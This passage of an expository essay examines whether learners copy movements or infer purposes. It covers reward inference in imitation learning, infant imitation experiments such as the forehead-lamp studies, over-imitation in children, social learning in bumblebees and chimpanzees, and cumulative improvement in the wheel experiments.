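Rubbing a stick is the best action whether the elder wants fire or smoke, so watching it a thousand times won't show which reward the elder is after. Now suppose a neighbour offers burning charcoal, which gives off almost no smoke and takes an effort of 1 to fetch. It is worth 9 to an elder who wants fire and −1 to one who wants smoke, so the elder will take it if the goal is fire and keep rubbing if the goal is smoke.

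Behaviour also can't show whether the elder values a step for itself. If we add a bonus of 3 for having kindling ready, and take it back when the kindling burns or the day ends, the day's total stays the same, and so does the best course of action. Yet the elder seems to like having kindling under this reward, and to use it only as a means to fire under the original one, a difference that Deutsch's learner has to know.

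Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a learner can perform as well as a demonstrator without identifying the reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, which for tending a fire might be heat, smoke and effort. If the learner produces the same average amount of each feature as the demonstrator, it does equally well whatever the weights are. This guarantee applies only while the learner can match those amounts. If the fuel changes to charcoal, which gives off less smoke, the learner may no longer be able to match them, and it then has to know whether smoke matters.

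Inferred goals can also rest on false cues. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments that trained a reward function on people's choices between pairs of robot performances. Causal confusion appeared in all three tasks, even with many comparisons.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) argue that a learner cannot rely on picking the simplest goal that fits when the demonstrator might be making mistakes. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. An elder would rub the stick if they wanted fire and planned well, if they hated fire and always picked the worst action for their own wants, or if they wanted nothing and followed a fixed routine.

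These three elders can act identically in every possible situation, so no observation can distinguish them. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Only two minus signs are needed to turn the fire-lover who plans well into the fire-hater who plans badly. The routine is about as short as a description of the behaviour itself, and no combination of planner and reward that produces the behaviour can be much shorter. The true account of a real person will probably be longer, because it also has to specify which of their actions are mistakes.

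These accounts make the same predictions, so a learner that only wants to predict what the elder will do does not have to choose between them, but one that wants to make fire sometimes does. For example, if the elder always rubs with wet hands, the novice has to decide whether this is a bad habit or part of the method.

People get round the problem by assuming that others want fairly ordinary things and are reasonably good at getting them. Inverse planning similarly treats more efficient routes to a goal as more likely. These assumptions are often sensible, but they don't come from the observed behaviour, so inferring goals requires a bias, just as copying does.

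### Inferring intent from a few demonstrations

Some systems now infer goals from very little evidence. Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, studied videos of someone moving a box of crackers into a storage area and then a bowl onto a stove. The person may have wanted to store the box or only to move it out of the way. Their system compares the path the box took with the most efficient path for each purpose. If the box went much further than was needed to clear the way, storage is the better explanation. In tests on 96 videos, this reasoning improved the success rate by over 20 per cent.

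Rational Inverse Reasoning, the method of Zandonati and colleagues, also accounts for how unlikely the demonstration would be if a detail were accidental. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. If only 2 per cent of the easy ways to move the mug keep it upright, an upright mug is 50 times as likely if the person intended it as if they didn't. This is a practical answer to Popper's question of which features to observe, although the system must already be able to describe a mug as upright.

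They first tested the method on 35 tasks in which a simulated agent slid coloured shapes around a tabletop. The baseline was a similar model that wrote and revised an account of the demonstrator's intention but had no planner to check whether the behaviour made sense given that intention. The table gives success rates in new scenes.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner checks | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
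| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

They then gave a real robot arm four sorting and tidying tasks, with demonstrations lasting two to four minutes. The method found the right intention in three of the four tasks, with one demonstration or three, while the versions without planner checks never found it. Its plans succeeded in 42 per cent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the checks, the success rate after three demonstrations fell to 10 per cent. These rates measure whether the plan was right in a reconstructed scene. The physical arm also missed or dropped some objects.

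None of the baselines was a cloned policy, so the experiments don't measure how much better inferring goals is than copying actions. The robot also started with a planner that could already pick up, move and place objects, and it learned no new movements. The results show that a learner with the necessary skills can use purposes to learn a lot from one demonstration, but not that a learner without any idea of purposes would fail after a thousand demonstrations.

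### When inferring the goal helps

Foster and colleagues' limit gives a rough idea of how many fewer demonstrations a learner needs if it infers a goal instead of copying actions. Suppose a task has 20 kinds of situation with four possible actions in each. There are 4^20 possible rules, so log|Π| is about 28. If the learner instead has a list of ten possible goals and a planner that turns each into a rule, there are only ten candidates, so log|Π| is about 2.3. By this limit, the second learner needs about one-twelfth as many demonstrations. With 1,000 kinds of situation, it needs about one six-hundredth as many. This advantage disappears if the real goal isn't on the list or the planner is wrong about what actions do.

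Knowing the goal also helps when the surroundings change, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give as a main reason to use inverse reinforcement learning. However many demonstrations a cloned policy is trained on, they provide no evidence about situations unlike the ones they cover. The same problem arises when something blocks the usual method, such as when all the wood is too hard to cut.

When demonstrations are plentiful and future conditions resemble those in the demonstrations, inferring the goal improves little on a good cloned policy. It also takes more computation, because the learner has to solve a planning problem for each goal it considers. Corrections from the demonstrator reduce the advantage of inferring goals further. For some skills, the goal is also no shorter to describe than the actions. Someone learning a dance has to reproduce the movements themselves, so a description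 of the goal has to include every step.

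## Whether infants and children copy movements or purposes

Toddlers can copy an unfamiliar act after seeing it only a few times, too few for Byrne's parsing to work. They may learn this quickly because they work out what adults are trying to do. Psychologists can't ask a one-year-old what an action was for, so they design demonstrations after which a child who copies the movements will behave differently from one who copies the purpose.

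### Completing an act that failed

An adult who tries something and fails may reveal a purpose without showing the movements that achieve it. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, used such failures to test forty 18-month-olds with five unfamiliar objects. One was a dumbbell made of two tightly fitting pieces. Ten children watched an adult pull it apart. Another ten saw the adult try three times, but each time a hand slipped off the end. With other objects, the adult aimed a stick at a button and missed, or dropped a string of beads outside a cylinder instead of into it. The other twenty children were in two control groups, one of which watched the adult handle the objects without attempting the acts.

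Each child then had 20 seconds with each object. Those who had seen only failures completed the acts about as often as those who had seen successes, and more often than the control groups. In a second experiment, a machine with two pincers made the same failed movements with the dumbbell. Children who watched the machine were less likely to pull the dumbbell apart than children who watched a person. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not machines, as having goals.

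Parsing the failures could not have revealed the completed act, because none of them contained it. But a toddler might discover that a dumbbell comes apart without knowing that the adult wanted to pull it apart. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) point out in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* that the failures revealed more about the objects than the control demonstrations did. For example, the beads crossed the rim of the cylinder in the failures, but fell beside the cylinder without touching it in the control.

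They tested this idea on 19-month-olds with copies of Meltzoff's objects. Some children saw how each object looked before and after the act, while a screen hid what the adult did. In a second experiment, others saw the relevant parts touching but no attempt to complete the act. Within the 20 seconds, both groups produced as many completed acts as children who had watched a failure or a success. Toddlers can therefore produce these acts without seeing anyone attempt them.

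Children may still learn from a failed attempt when they do see one. But when Huang and colleagues counted only the first thing each child did with an object, children who had seen the complete act produced it more often than those who had seen failures. If the children who saw failures had worked out the aim just as clearly, they should have acted on it just as promptly. They may have found the solution partly by handling the objects. This explanation fits the comparison with the machine less well, since the dumbbell moved in much the same way for the person and the machine. However, toddlers may be less inclined to copy machines.

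### Showing the aim first

Another approach is to tell children the aim and see whether they learn more. In *Understanding "prior intentions" enables two-year-olds to imitatively learn a complex task* (2002), Carpenter, Call and Tomasello had 96 two-year-olds watch an adult pull out a pin and open the door of a box. Children in three conditions already knew what the adult intended to do, and they copied more successfully than children in the other two, who saw the demonstration either alone or with an irrelevant action.

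Knowing the aim might help only by drawing a child's attention to the right object. Fagard, Rat-Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool*, describe an experiment that controlled for this. The task was to use a rake to fetch a toy car that was out of reach. Infants of 16 months don't manage this unaided, and even at 22 months only about 30 per cent do. The experimenters divided seventy 16-month-olds into five groups of 14:

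- One group saw no demonstration.
- One saw an adult fetch the car with the rake.
- One first saw the adult stretch towards the car and heard her say "I can't get it", and then saw her use the rake.
- One saw the car move by itself, pulled by a hidden magnet, before the demonstration.
- One saw the adult stretch towards an empty part of the table before the demonstration.

Infants who had seen the experimenter reach for the car used the rake on the toy more than any other group, although many of them still failed to retrieve it. Seeing the car move or the arm stretch did not have the same effect, so the infants probably benefited from knowing what she wanted.

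But infants can also learn to use the rake by watching repeated demonstrations. In another experiment, ten infants watched an adult rake in eight toys a session without comment, for a total of nearly 50 demonstrations over six weeks. Eight others had five minutes a session to play with the rake and toys. By 16 months, only the infants who had watched the adult had improved. Byrne describes this kind of learning, although an adult who keeps pulling toys towards an infant also makes the aim fairly obvious. Together, the two experiments suggest that infants need fewer demonstrations when they know the aim, as learning theory would predict.

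A child who doesn't copy an action may still have understood it. Fagard and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an adult fetched a toy with the rake and then threw it on the floor. Of the 18-month-olds who watched, all ten who laughed went on to use the rake successfully, but only four of the 20 who didn't laugh did. The infants who laughed may already have been more advanced, or being in a good mood may have helped them learn.

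### Accidents and glances

Infants also treat accidents differently from deliberate acts. In 1998 Malinda Carpenter, Nameera Akhtar and Michael Tomasello showed infants aged 14 to 18 months pairs of actions on objects. The adult said "There!" after intended actions and "Whoops!" after accidental ones. The infants copied almost twice as many intended actions as accidental ones. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* describes a version of the task in which the experimenter lifts a flap and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!", and a fish appears. A child passes if they press the button and leave the flap alone.

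A child could pass this version by copying only the last action before the fish appears. Reversing the order of the actions would rule that out, but the child may still have learned that people don't repeat whatever comes before a "Whoops!". With that rule, the child could decide what to copy without any idea of what the adult wanted.

Sieber and colleagues looked for signs of goal understanding in infants' eye movements. An experimenter took the hat off the toy pig and put it back on while an eye tracker recorded where 104 twelve-month-olds were looking. Eighteen of the infants later put the hat back on the pig. During the demonstration, these infants had looked at the pig's head an average of 493 milliseconds before the hat arrived, compared with 245 milliseconds for the rest. The explanation view predicts this difference, but the infants who copied also scored higher on a test of cognitive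 development. After the researchers controlled for those scores, the link between looking ahead and copying was no longer statistically significant.

The infants who didn't copy also looked ahead, so anticipating the goal was not enough for imitation. The infants already knew the goal, because the pig had been wearing the hat when they first saw it. An earlier experiment by Anja Gampe and colleagues compared a familiar action, hammering, with an unfamiliar way of doing the same job. Infants who looked ahead sooner were more likely to copy the hammering, but no more likely to copy the unfamiliar action. Deutsch's claim is about new behaviour, so the unfamiliar action is more relevant.

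### Turning on a lamp with the forehead

The longest dispute is about an experiment published in 1988, in which Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult turning on a lamp by leaning forward and pressing it with his forehead. A week later, eight of 12 infants did the same, while none of the infants who had not seen the action did it.

In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király gave the adult a reason to use her forehead in one condition by having her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. In the other condition, her hands were free. Of the 14-month-olds who saw her with free hands, 69 per cent used their own foreheads, compared with 21 per cent of those who saw her holding the blanket.

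Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants imitate rationally. On this account, as Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) explain in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, infants expect people to use the most efficient means available. If the adult uses her head when her hands are free, the head may have some advantage worth exploring. If her hands are busy, she has no better option, but the infant can still use their hands. Similarly, a novice who sees the elder steady the wood with one foot has reason to copy this if the elder's hands are free, but not if the elder is holding a baby.

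Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket had simply distracted the infants. They repeated the original experiment with 14 infants in each group and got much the same result: 71 per cent used their foreheads when the adult's hands were free, and 29 per cent when her hands were busy. For a third group, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball by kicking it. These infants had even more opportunity to notice that her hands were busy, so few should have copied her if the rational account is right. But 11 of the 15 (73 per cent) used their foreheads. Beisert and colleagues argue that these infants had got used to the blanket and could concentrate on what her head was doing.

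They also tried adding a distraction by placing two red smiley faces on the table while the adult's hands were free. Eight of 15 infants (53 per cent) used their foreheads. This rate fell between those of the two original conditions and did not differ significantly from either.

Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation, motor resonance, which depends on posture. Infants lean on their hands when they press the lamp with their forehead. When the adult's hands were free, they were also on the table, so the infants saw a movement that matched one they could make. Paulus and colleagues found that infants seldom copied her when she held her hands in the air, or kept them free under a blanket fastened with a large button. Infants copied her much more when she rested her hands on the table with a ball in each. The rational account seems to predict the opposite in all three cases.

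Buttelmann and Zmyj reply that infants may not know what a button does, and may have thought that the hands under the blanket were busy. The infants who were used to the blanket copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were not on the table, which is a problem for motor resonance. Beisert and colleagues think that distraction can also explain Paulus's results, since raised hands and a buttoned blanket are both strange sights. But when Paulus and colleagues later mounted the lamp so that infants could reach it without leaning on their hands, the difference in copying between the busy-hands and free-hands conditions disappeared. Motor resonance predicts this result, but distraction by the blanket does not obviously predict it.

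Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no difference between the conditions. Of the 37 infants who saw an adult whose hands were covered by the blanket, 17 used their foreheads, as did 12 of the 26 who saw her hands. Only two of 41 infants did so without a demonstration, so the infants were copying. But the adult in this experiment did not shiver or say she was cold, so the infants had less reason to think she needed the blanket.

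The table includes a later experiment by Király and colleagues. They found the original pattern again when the adult spoke to the infants and looked at them, but a much weaker pattern when she did neither.

| Experiment | Infants | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands busy or covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 27 | 69% | 21% |
| Király and colleagues | 34 | 65% | 24% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 28 | 71% | 29% |
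| Beisert and colleagues, used to the blanket | 15 | – | 73% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 63 | 46% | 46% |

Speaking to a child may help show that an act is worth learning. According to *Why Do Child-Directed Interactions Support Imitative Learning in Young Children?*, 18-month-olds are more likely to copy acts with unclear effects when an adult engages with them directly, but 24-month-olds copy them just as often when they only watch.

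### What such small experiments can detect

Suppose the true rates of copying in two conditions are p₁ and p₂. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level, an experimenter needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

infants in each group. If the true rates are 70 and 30 per cent, n is about 21. If they are 50 and 40 per cent, it is about 385. With 14 infants a group, the chance of detecting even the larger difference is only about 64 per cent.

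We can therefore conclude very little from the result with the smiley faces. If the true rates were the 71 and 53 per cent that Beisert and colleagues observed, they would have needed about 109 infants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Their estimate from repeating the original experiment is also imprecise. The observed difference was 43 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 to 76.

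The 2017 experiment was larger and had about a 93 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 70 per cent versus 30 per cent. Its result is good evidence that the effect is not that large when the adult gives no sign of being cold. But the data are still compatible with a difference of 20 points in either direction.

The strongest evidence against the rational account comes from the infants who were used to the blanket, but there were only 15 of them. If their result holds up, infants of this age copy an odd method whenever they take it in properly, without first considering why the adult chose it. This would support the copying view, but only for one simple act. The infants also pressed the lamp with their hands, so they didn't need the adult's method to turn on the light.

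### Rational imitation in dogs

Friederike Range, Zsófia Virányi and Ludwig Huber adapted the experiment for dogs in 2007. A trained dog pulled a rod with her paw, although dogs prefer to use their mouths. The dogs that watched her used their own mouths when she had a ball in hers, but copied the paw action when her mouth was empty.

A ball can distract a dog just as a blanket can distract an infant. Beisert and colleagues suggest that a simpler explanation of this kind may account for the dogs' behaviour and for similar results with chimpanzees raised by humans. They note that Juliane Kaminski and colleagues had already offered such an explanation for the dogs.

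Huber (2026), in *Popperian Dogs*, still regards the dogs' behaviour as selective imitation based on efficiency. He leaves open whether they think about what the other dog intends or consider only the visible action, result and obstacle. Even if infants do imitate rationally, they too may be reasoning about efficient ways to light a lamp rather than about the adult's mind.

### Copying steps that do nothing

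Older children copy even steps that visibly contribute nothing to the result, which psychologists call over-imitation. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top before using it to fetch the reward through an opening lower down. Both chimpanzees and children copied the poking when the box was opaque. A transparent box let them see that the stick only hit a false ceiling, and the chimpanzees then mostly skipped the poking, but the children still copied it.

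Adults also copy useless steps, even when they don't know they are being tested. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, placed a similar transparent box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter posing as a visitor removed a bolt, poked the false ceiling and then took out the reward, a note. She moved away before the real visitor tried the box. Adults copied as much as children did. Of the 100 visitors who had watched her and got the reward, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 visitors who had not watched anyone.

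Researchers have not found over-imitation in other primates, but this may be because apes copy less than children do, rather than because they understand the box better. An ape that pays little attention to technique and heads straight for the food will leave out useless steps without having worked out that they are useless. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, reviewed experiments on apes that people had raised or trained, and found that even these apes copied familiar actions much better than new ones. In one comparison, 30-month-old children were almost twice as accurate as such apes at copying simple, familiar actions on objects. Over-imitation may not be unique to humans, since Huber includes it among the forms of social learning that dogs have shown.

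### Why children keep the useless steps

In 2007, Derek Lyons and colleagues, who coined the term over-imitation, argued that children copy useless steps because they automatically assume that whatever an adult deliberately does to an unfamiliar object is necessary. Children went on copying these steps even when they were in a hurry.

The affiliative explanation is that children want to be like the demonstrator. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, describe an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds saw one adult open a box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. The children were more likely to use the inefficient method if the adult who had demonstrated it was in the room.

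On the normative explanation, children think the useless steps are part of the proper way to do the task. Children aged three to six copy such steps more when an adult describes them as a convention. Rizvanović and colleagues expected children to copy a useless step more if two adults performed it together, because joint actions might look more like conventions. They tested 101 children and found similar rates of copying whether one adult or two performed the step. But the box they used was opaque, so the children could reasonably have thought the step did something inside it.

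Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested whether children would copy someone they had reason to dislike. Each child watched one adult tear up another person's picture and a second adult comfort the victim. One of these two adults then used a magnetic rod to get a marble out of a transparent box, adding four useless acts. The child took a turn, the other adult got a marble out without the useless acts, and the child tried again. The table combines the results for all 61 children who saw the demonstrations, most of them aged five or six, and compares them with 28 who saw none.

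| Useless act | No demonstration | After the inefficient demonstration | After the efficient demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button on the box | 11% | 74% | 48% |
| Pushing a lever on the box | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| Tapping the rod on one's palm | 0% | 38% | 15% |
| Clapping | 0% | 16% | 11% |

Schleihauf and Hoehl emphasise that children copy actions on the box much more than actions that don't touch it. This fits the causal explanation, because a button might affect the box and a clap could not. But half of the children pushed the lever without any demonstration, so much of the lever-pushing was probably play. The causal explanation also accounts poorly for children tapping the rod on their palms, which has no obvious way of affecting the box, yet rose from none of the children to 38 per cent with a demonstration.

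The adult's kindness made no significant difference overall. Children copied an average of 2.1 useless acts from the kind adult and 1.6 from the unkind one, but the groups were too small to show that kindness doesn't matter. The biggest difference was in the tapping, which 15 of 28 children copied from the kind adult and 8 of 33 copied from the unkind one. This is one of four comparisons and could be chance, but the affiliative explanation would predict it. Schleihauf and Hoehl think both kinds of explanation are right. On their account, children unthinkingly copy steps that look useful, while social motives matter more once a child considers whether a step is necessary.

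Over-imitation looks like strong evidence against the explanation view. Deutsch says a learner must know what each part of a behaviour contributes, but a child who presses a useless button can't know this, because the button contributes nothing. He could reply that the child has guessed wrongly that the button works, or rightly that pressing it is part of a game. The guess about a game is plausible for the tapping and for children who copy more when the demonstrator is present. It is less plausible at the zoo, where the visitors thought the demonstrator was a stranger playing with a box, and she had already left.

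Byrne's parsing gives a simple account of much of this behaviour. In an inefficient demonstration, every step occurs every time, so the learner keeps them all. Seeing an efficient demonstration makes the useless steps look optional, and children do perform them less. But parsing alone would not lead a child to copy pressing the button more readily than clapping. Children seem to have some idea of what sort of action could affect a box, and copy accordingly.

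If Lyons and colleagues are right, children only have to notice that the adult pressed the button on purpose, and can copy the step without knowing what the button does or why the adult pressed it. They still make some use of aims, since they have to distinguish deliberate acts from accidents. But they can rely on the adult's reasons without guessing them, which Deutsch says is impossible for behaviour that is both new and complex. These experiments can't settle whether children could learn a whole craft this way, because each useless step is easy to perform and the boxes take only a few steps to open.

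## Whether skills can pass between animals or people who do not understand them

The useless steps that children over-imitate are easy to perform. A more direct test of Deutsch's claim would show learners a skill that they don't understand and can't work out alone, and see whether they pick it up. Two animal experiments from 2024 used skills that the learners couldn't work out alone. It is harder to establish that learners don't understand a skill, because researchers can't ask a bee or a chimpanzee what it thinks a procedure is for. People can answer, but they usually have some idea of what others are trying to do.

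### Bumblebees and a two-step box

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment using a box with sugar solution under a clear lid. Pushing a red tab turned the lid, but a blue tab blocked the red one. A bee had to push the blue tab aside first, and got no reward for this step.

Untaught bees never opened the two-step box. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24. A bee pushed a blue tab all the way only once. In an earlier experiment with a one-step box, 13 bees from two colonies without a demonstrator had learned to open it. Even teaching bees to open the two-step box was hard. They would not push the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it, and the training took about two days.

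Fifteen other bees then each foraged alongside a trained demonstrator for up to 13 hours. Five of them later opened the box alone in a test, although none had ever received a reward for pushing the blue tab. Only two of the five became proficient, opening at least ten boxes in later solo sessions. However, the experimenters had used two of the other three to try out those sessions and excluded their results, so only one bee clearly failed to become proficient.

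Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, went round and then pushed the red one, while others squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. All five successful learners were among the ten bees that watched a squeezing demonstrator, and the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes all failed. This may be chance, because all five successes would still fall among those ten bees about one time in 12 if the technique made no difference. But Bridges and colleagues plausibly suggest that squeezing brings the first push closer to the sugar in time and space, which makes it easier for a bee to associate the two.

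The learners may have simply followed the demonstrator rather than copied what they saw. They often walked just behind it, sometimes touching it with their antennae, and looped round the red tab when it did. A bee that closely follows a squeezing bee ends up squeezing too, without having to solve the correspondence problem of turning something it sees into a movement. The successful bees spent about twice as long following as the others did, but with so few bees the difference was not statistically significant.

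Opening the box is novel compared with what untaught bees do, but it is barely complex. Two steps can go in only two orders, compared with 720 for six steps, and squeezing merges them into one movement. The task was hard because the first push brought no reward, not because there were many orders to try. Deutsch can reasonably call it a simple act. Still, the bees learned something from one another that they apparently could not discover alone, and there is little sign that they understood it. Even trained demonstrators often pushed at the blocked red tab before turning to the blue one. A bee that knew what the blue tab did would have no reason to do this, unless the sight of the sugar distracted it.

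### Chimpanzees and a peanut machine

A second experiment used a longer sequence of actions. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) studied 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. Each group had a machine that gave out peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball into a hole, and push the drawer back.

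For three months, about 75 balls lay around each machine. The chimpanzees tried repeatedly to get the peanuts, and each group once broke the lid off, but none of them operated the drawer. They apparently had no success in the next eight months either, since caretakers never found a ball inside.

The experimenters then trained one female from each group out of sight of the others. Over the next two months, each group had 39 two-hour sessions with its trained female present, and 14 other chimpanzees learned to work the machine. Each of the 14 had been within 1.5 metres of at least nine successful attempts before succeeding. One chimpanzee, Rachel, learned after nine observations and went on to work the machine 926 times, but another, Renate, was nearby for 406 successes and never managed it.

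Chimpanzees that had seen more successes began to handle the machine sooner, and succeeded sooner once they had begun. The second effect is more informative, because seeing others eat peanuts could attract a chimpanzee to the machine without teaching it to use the drawer. On a cautious estimate, a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes learned 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none.

Besides introducing demonstrations in the second phase, the experimenters moved the machine to the mesh beside the indoor area and had a person supply the peanuts by hand. These other changes make the comparison with the first three months less reliable, but they don't explain why the chimpanzees that had seen more successes learned sooner.

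It is also unclear what the chimpanzees in Zambia learned by watching. Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, defend the view that animals mostly reinvent their tool skills individually, and that watching others only draws their attention to the right places and objects. They point out, for example, that two captive chimpanzees independently came up with a way of scooping algae that wild chimpanzees also use. The chimpanzees in Zambia might have learned only that the ball and the drawer mattered, and then found the sequence by trial and error. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think the animals probably learned how to perform the task from one another, but accept that further experiments are needed to settle this.

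If the chimpanzees did copy the sequence, they copied the arrangement of several familiar actions, as Byrne's model predicts. That would count against Deutsch's claim that apes' copying is drastically limited in complexity. But the experiment does not show that they copied without understanding the aim. The demonstrator ate peanuts each time, so it was easy to see what the procedure was for, though the chimpanzees could not learn by watching why putting a ball in a drawer should produce peanuts.

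### Striking flakes from stone

Chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed at a harder skill. Bandini and Tennie (2023) gave four of them a peanut box with a rope holding its door shut, a block of flint and three hammerstones. A chimpanzee could open the box by striking a sharp flake off the flint and cutting the rope with it.

The experimenters gave help in six stages, beginning by cutting the rope with a kitchen knife. In the last stage, a person struck off a flake by hand, cut the rope with it and gave the chimpanzee the peanuts. None of the four chimpanzees made or used a flake. A female called Cleo came closest, pushing down on the rope with a whole block of flint.

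The explanation view can account for this if the chimpanzees never guessed what the striking was for. But they may also have had too few demonstrations. Each had three sessions in the last stage, and in each session the demonstrations stopped once it had probably seen one from start to finish. A chimpanzee may have seen only three full demonstrations, fewer than any of those that learned to use the peanut machine. Byrne's parsing would not be expected to work with so few.

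There are other possible explanations. The chimpanzees spent only about 16 per cent of the testing time handling the box, so they may not have been very interested. They were all at least 18 years old, whereas wild chimpanzees learn to crack nuts when young, over several years. They might also have paid more attention to another chimpanzee than to a person. In earlier experiments, two bonobos and an orangutan did learn to make and use flakes, but people had trained them as well as demonstrating the skill, and had physically guided the orangutan's movements. The orangutan experiment shows that an orangutan can perform the skill, but not that it can learn it by watching.

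### Removing the poison from cassava

People carry out long procedures that they can't fully explain, as Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, argues in The Secret of Our Success. One chapter, discussed in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, begins with cassava, or manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of their day making it safe, according to Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*. Darna Dufour and colleagues measured the cyanide and found that it fell at every stage until almost none was left. The Tukanoans do not know the chemistry behind this.

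Henrich calls such steps "causally opaque", because a person can't easily work out what they do or how much they matter. In a passage that New Liturgical Movement (2021) reproduces, Henrich imagines a mother who experiments with the procedure. She finds that a much shorter version gets rid of the bitter taste, and so has more time for her children. Years later, her family develops symptoms of chronic cyanide poisoning.

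This is a difficulty for Deutsch's account, which relies on learners correcting their wrong guesses. A novice whose fire fails knows at once that something was wrong, but a cook who leaves out a late step gets a meal that tastes fine, and she will notice no sign of the mistake for years. More experienced cooks can't see the cyanide either, so they could correct her only by saying that she has left out something people always do. Copying therefore seems to be a better explanation of how the late steps survive.

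However, only part of the procedure is opaque in this way. Cognition and Culture points out that the steps up to and including boiling remove most of the cyanide and have obvious effects, so people have a practical reason to keep them. The Tukanoans also seem to know the purpose of the whole procedure. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, report that they rely mainly on cassava that can produce a lot of cyanide, although less poisonous kinds are available. People who choose the more poisonous kind and spend hours processing it presumably know that the processing makes it fit to eat.

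### Improving a wheel without a theory

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether people can improve a device without understanding it. They used a wheel with four spokes, each holding a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. French students, in chains of five, tried to make the wheel roll a metre down a track as fast as possible. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each student then answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster.

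The wheel goes faster when its weights are near the axle, which makes it easier to turn, and when it is slightly heavier on the upper side facing down the slope, which makes it start faster. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth; the fastest possible speed was about 154. The average score on the questions was 4.6 out of 10 for the first student and 4.5 for the fifth.

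Students can improve the wheel without understanding it if they keep what works. Suppose a student starts from the faster of the two inherited arrangements, moves one weight, and keeps the change only if the wheel speeds up. The next student does the same, and the gains add up. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* concludes that such progress requires only selective copying of successful solutions.

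But the students had some useful intuitions. A chain of five students had only 25 attempts in total, about one for every 830 possible arrangements. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin points out that the students avoided arrangements that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. Morin argues that imperfect understanding is still some understanding.

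François Osiurak and colleagues, in Lyon, suspected that the test questions had failed to measure what the students learned. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that students could answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, which was always wrong. Students who assumed that the three answers were equally common would have lost about a third of their marks. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. This time, the students' understanding improved as the wheel got faster.

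In a follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, participants received only partial or degraded information from the person before them. The wheels still improved, understanding still increased, and the solutions became more alike. Participants couldn't copy information they never received, so they must have worked some of it out. This resembles Deutsch's view that learners rediscover what earlier people knew.

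In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. They removed the "no difference" option too, but scores on the questions were still unrelated to wheel speed, so the problem with that option can't be the only reason the first two experiments disagreed. They also asked each participant to write a theory for the next person, and scored it from 0 to 4. People who built faster wheels tended to write better theories.

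| Experiment | Measure of understanding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lille | Choosing the faster wheel, or "no difference" | No improvement along the chain |
| Lyon | Longer tests without "no difference" | Improved as the wheels got faster |
| Gothenburg | Choosing the faster wheel | No relationship with wheel speed |
| Gothenburg | Quality of written theory | Better theories went with faster wheels |

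Högberg and colleagues argue that the questions test the wrong skill, because participants practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them. This is fair, but the written theories don't show that understanding made the wheels faster. Participants wrote their theories after building, so someone who inherited a fast wheel could have worked out a theory by looking at the wheel. Asking some participants to explain their choices while they worked made no clear difference to the results.

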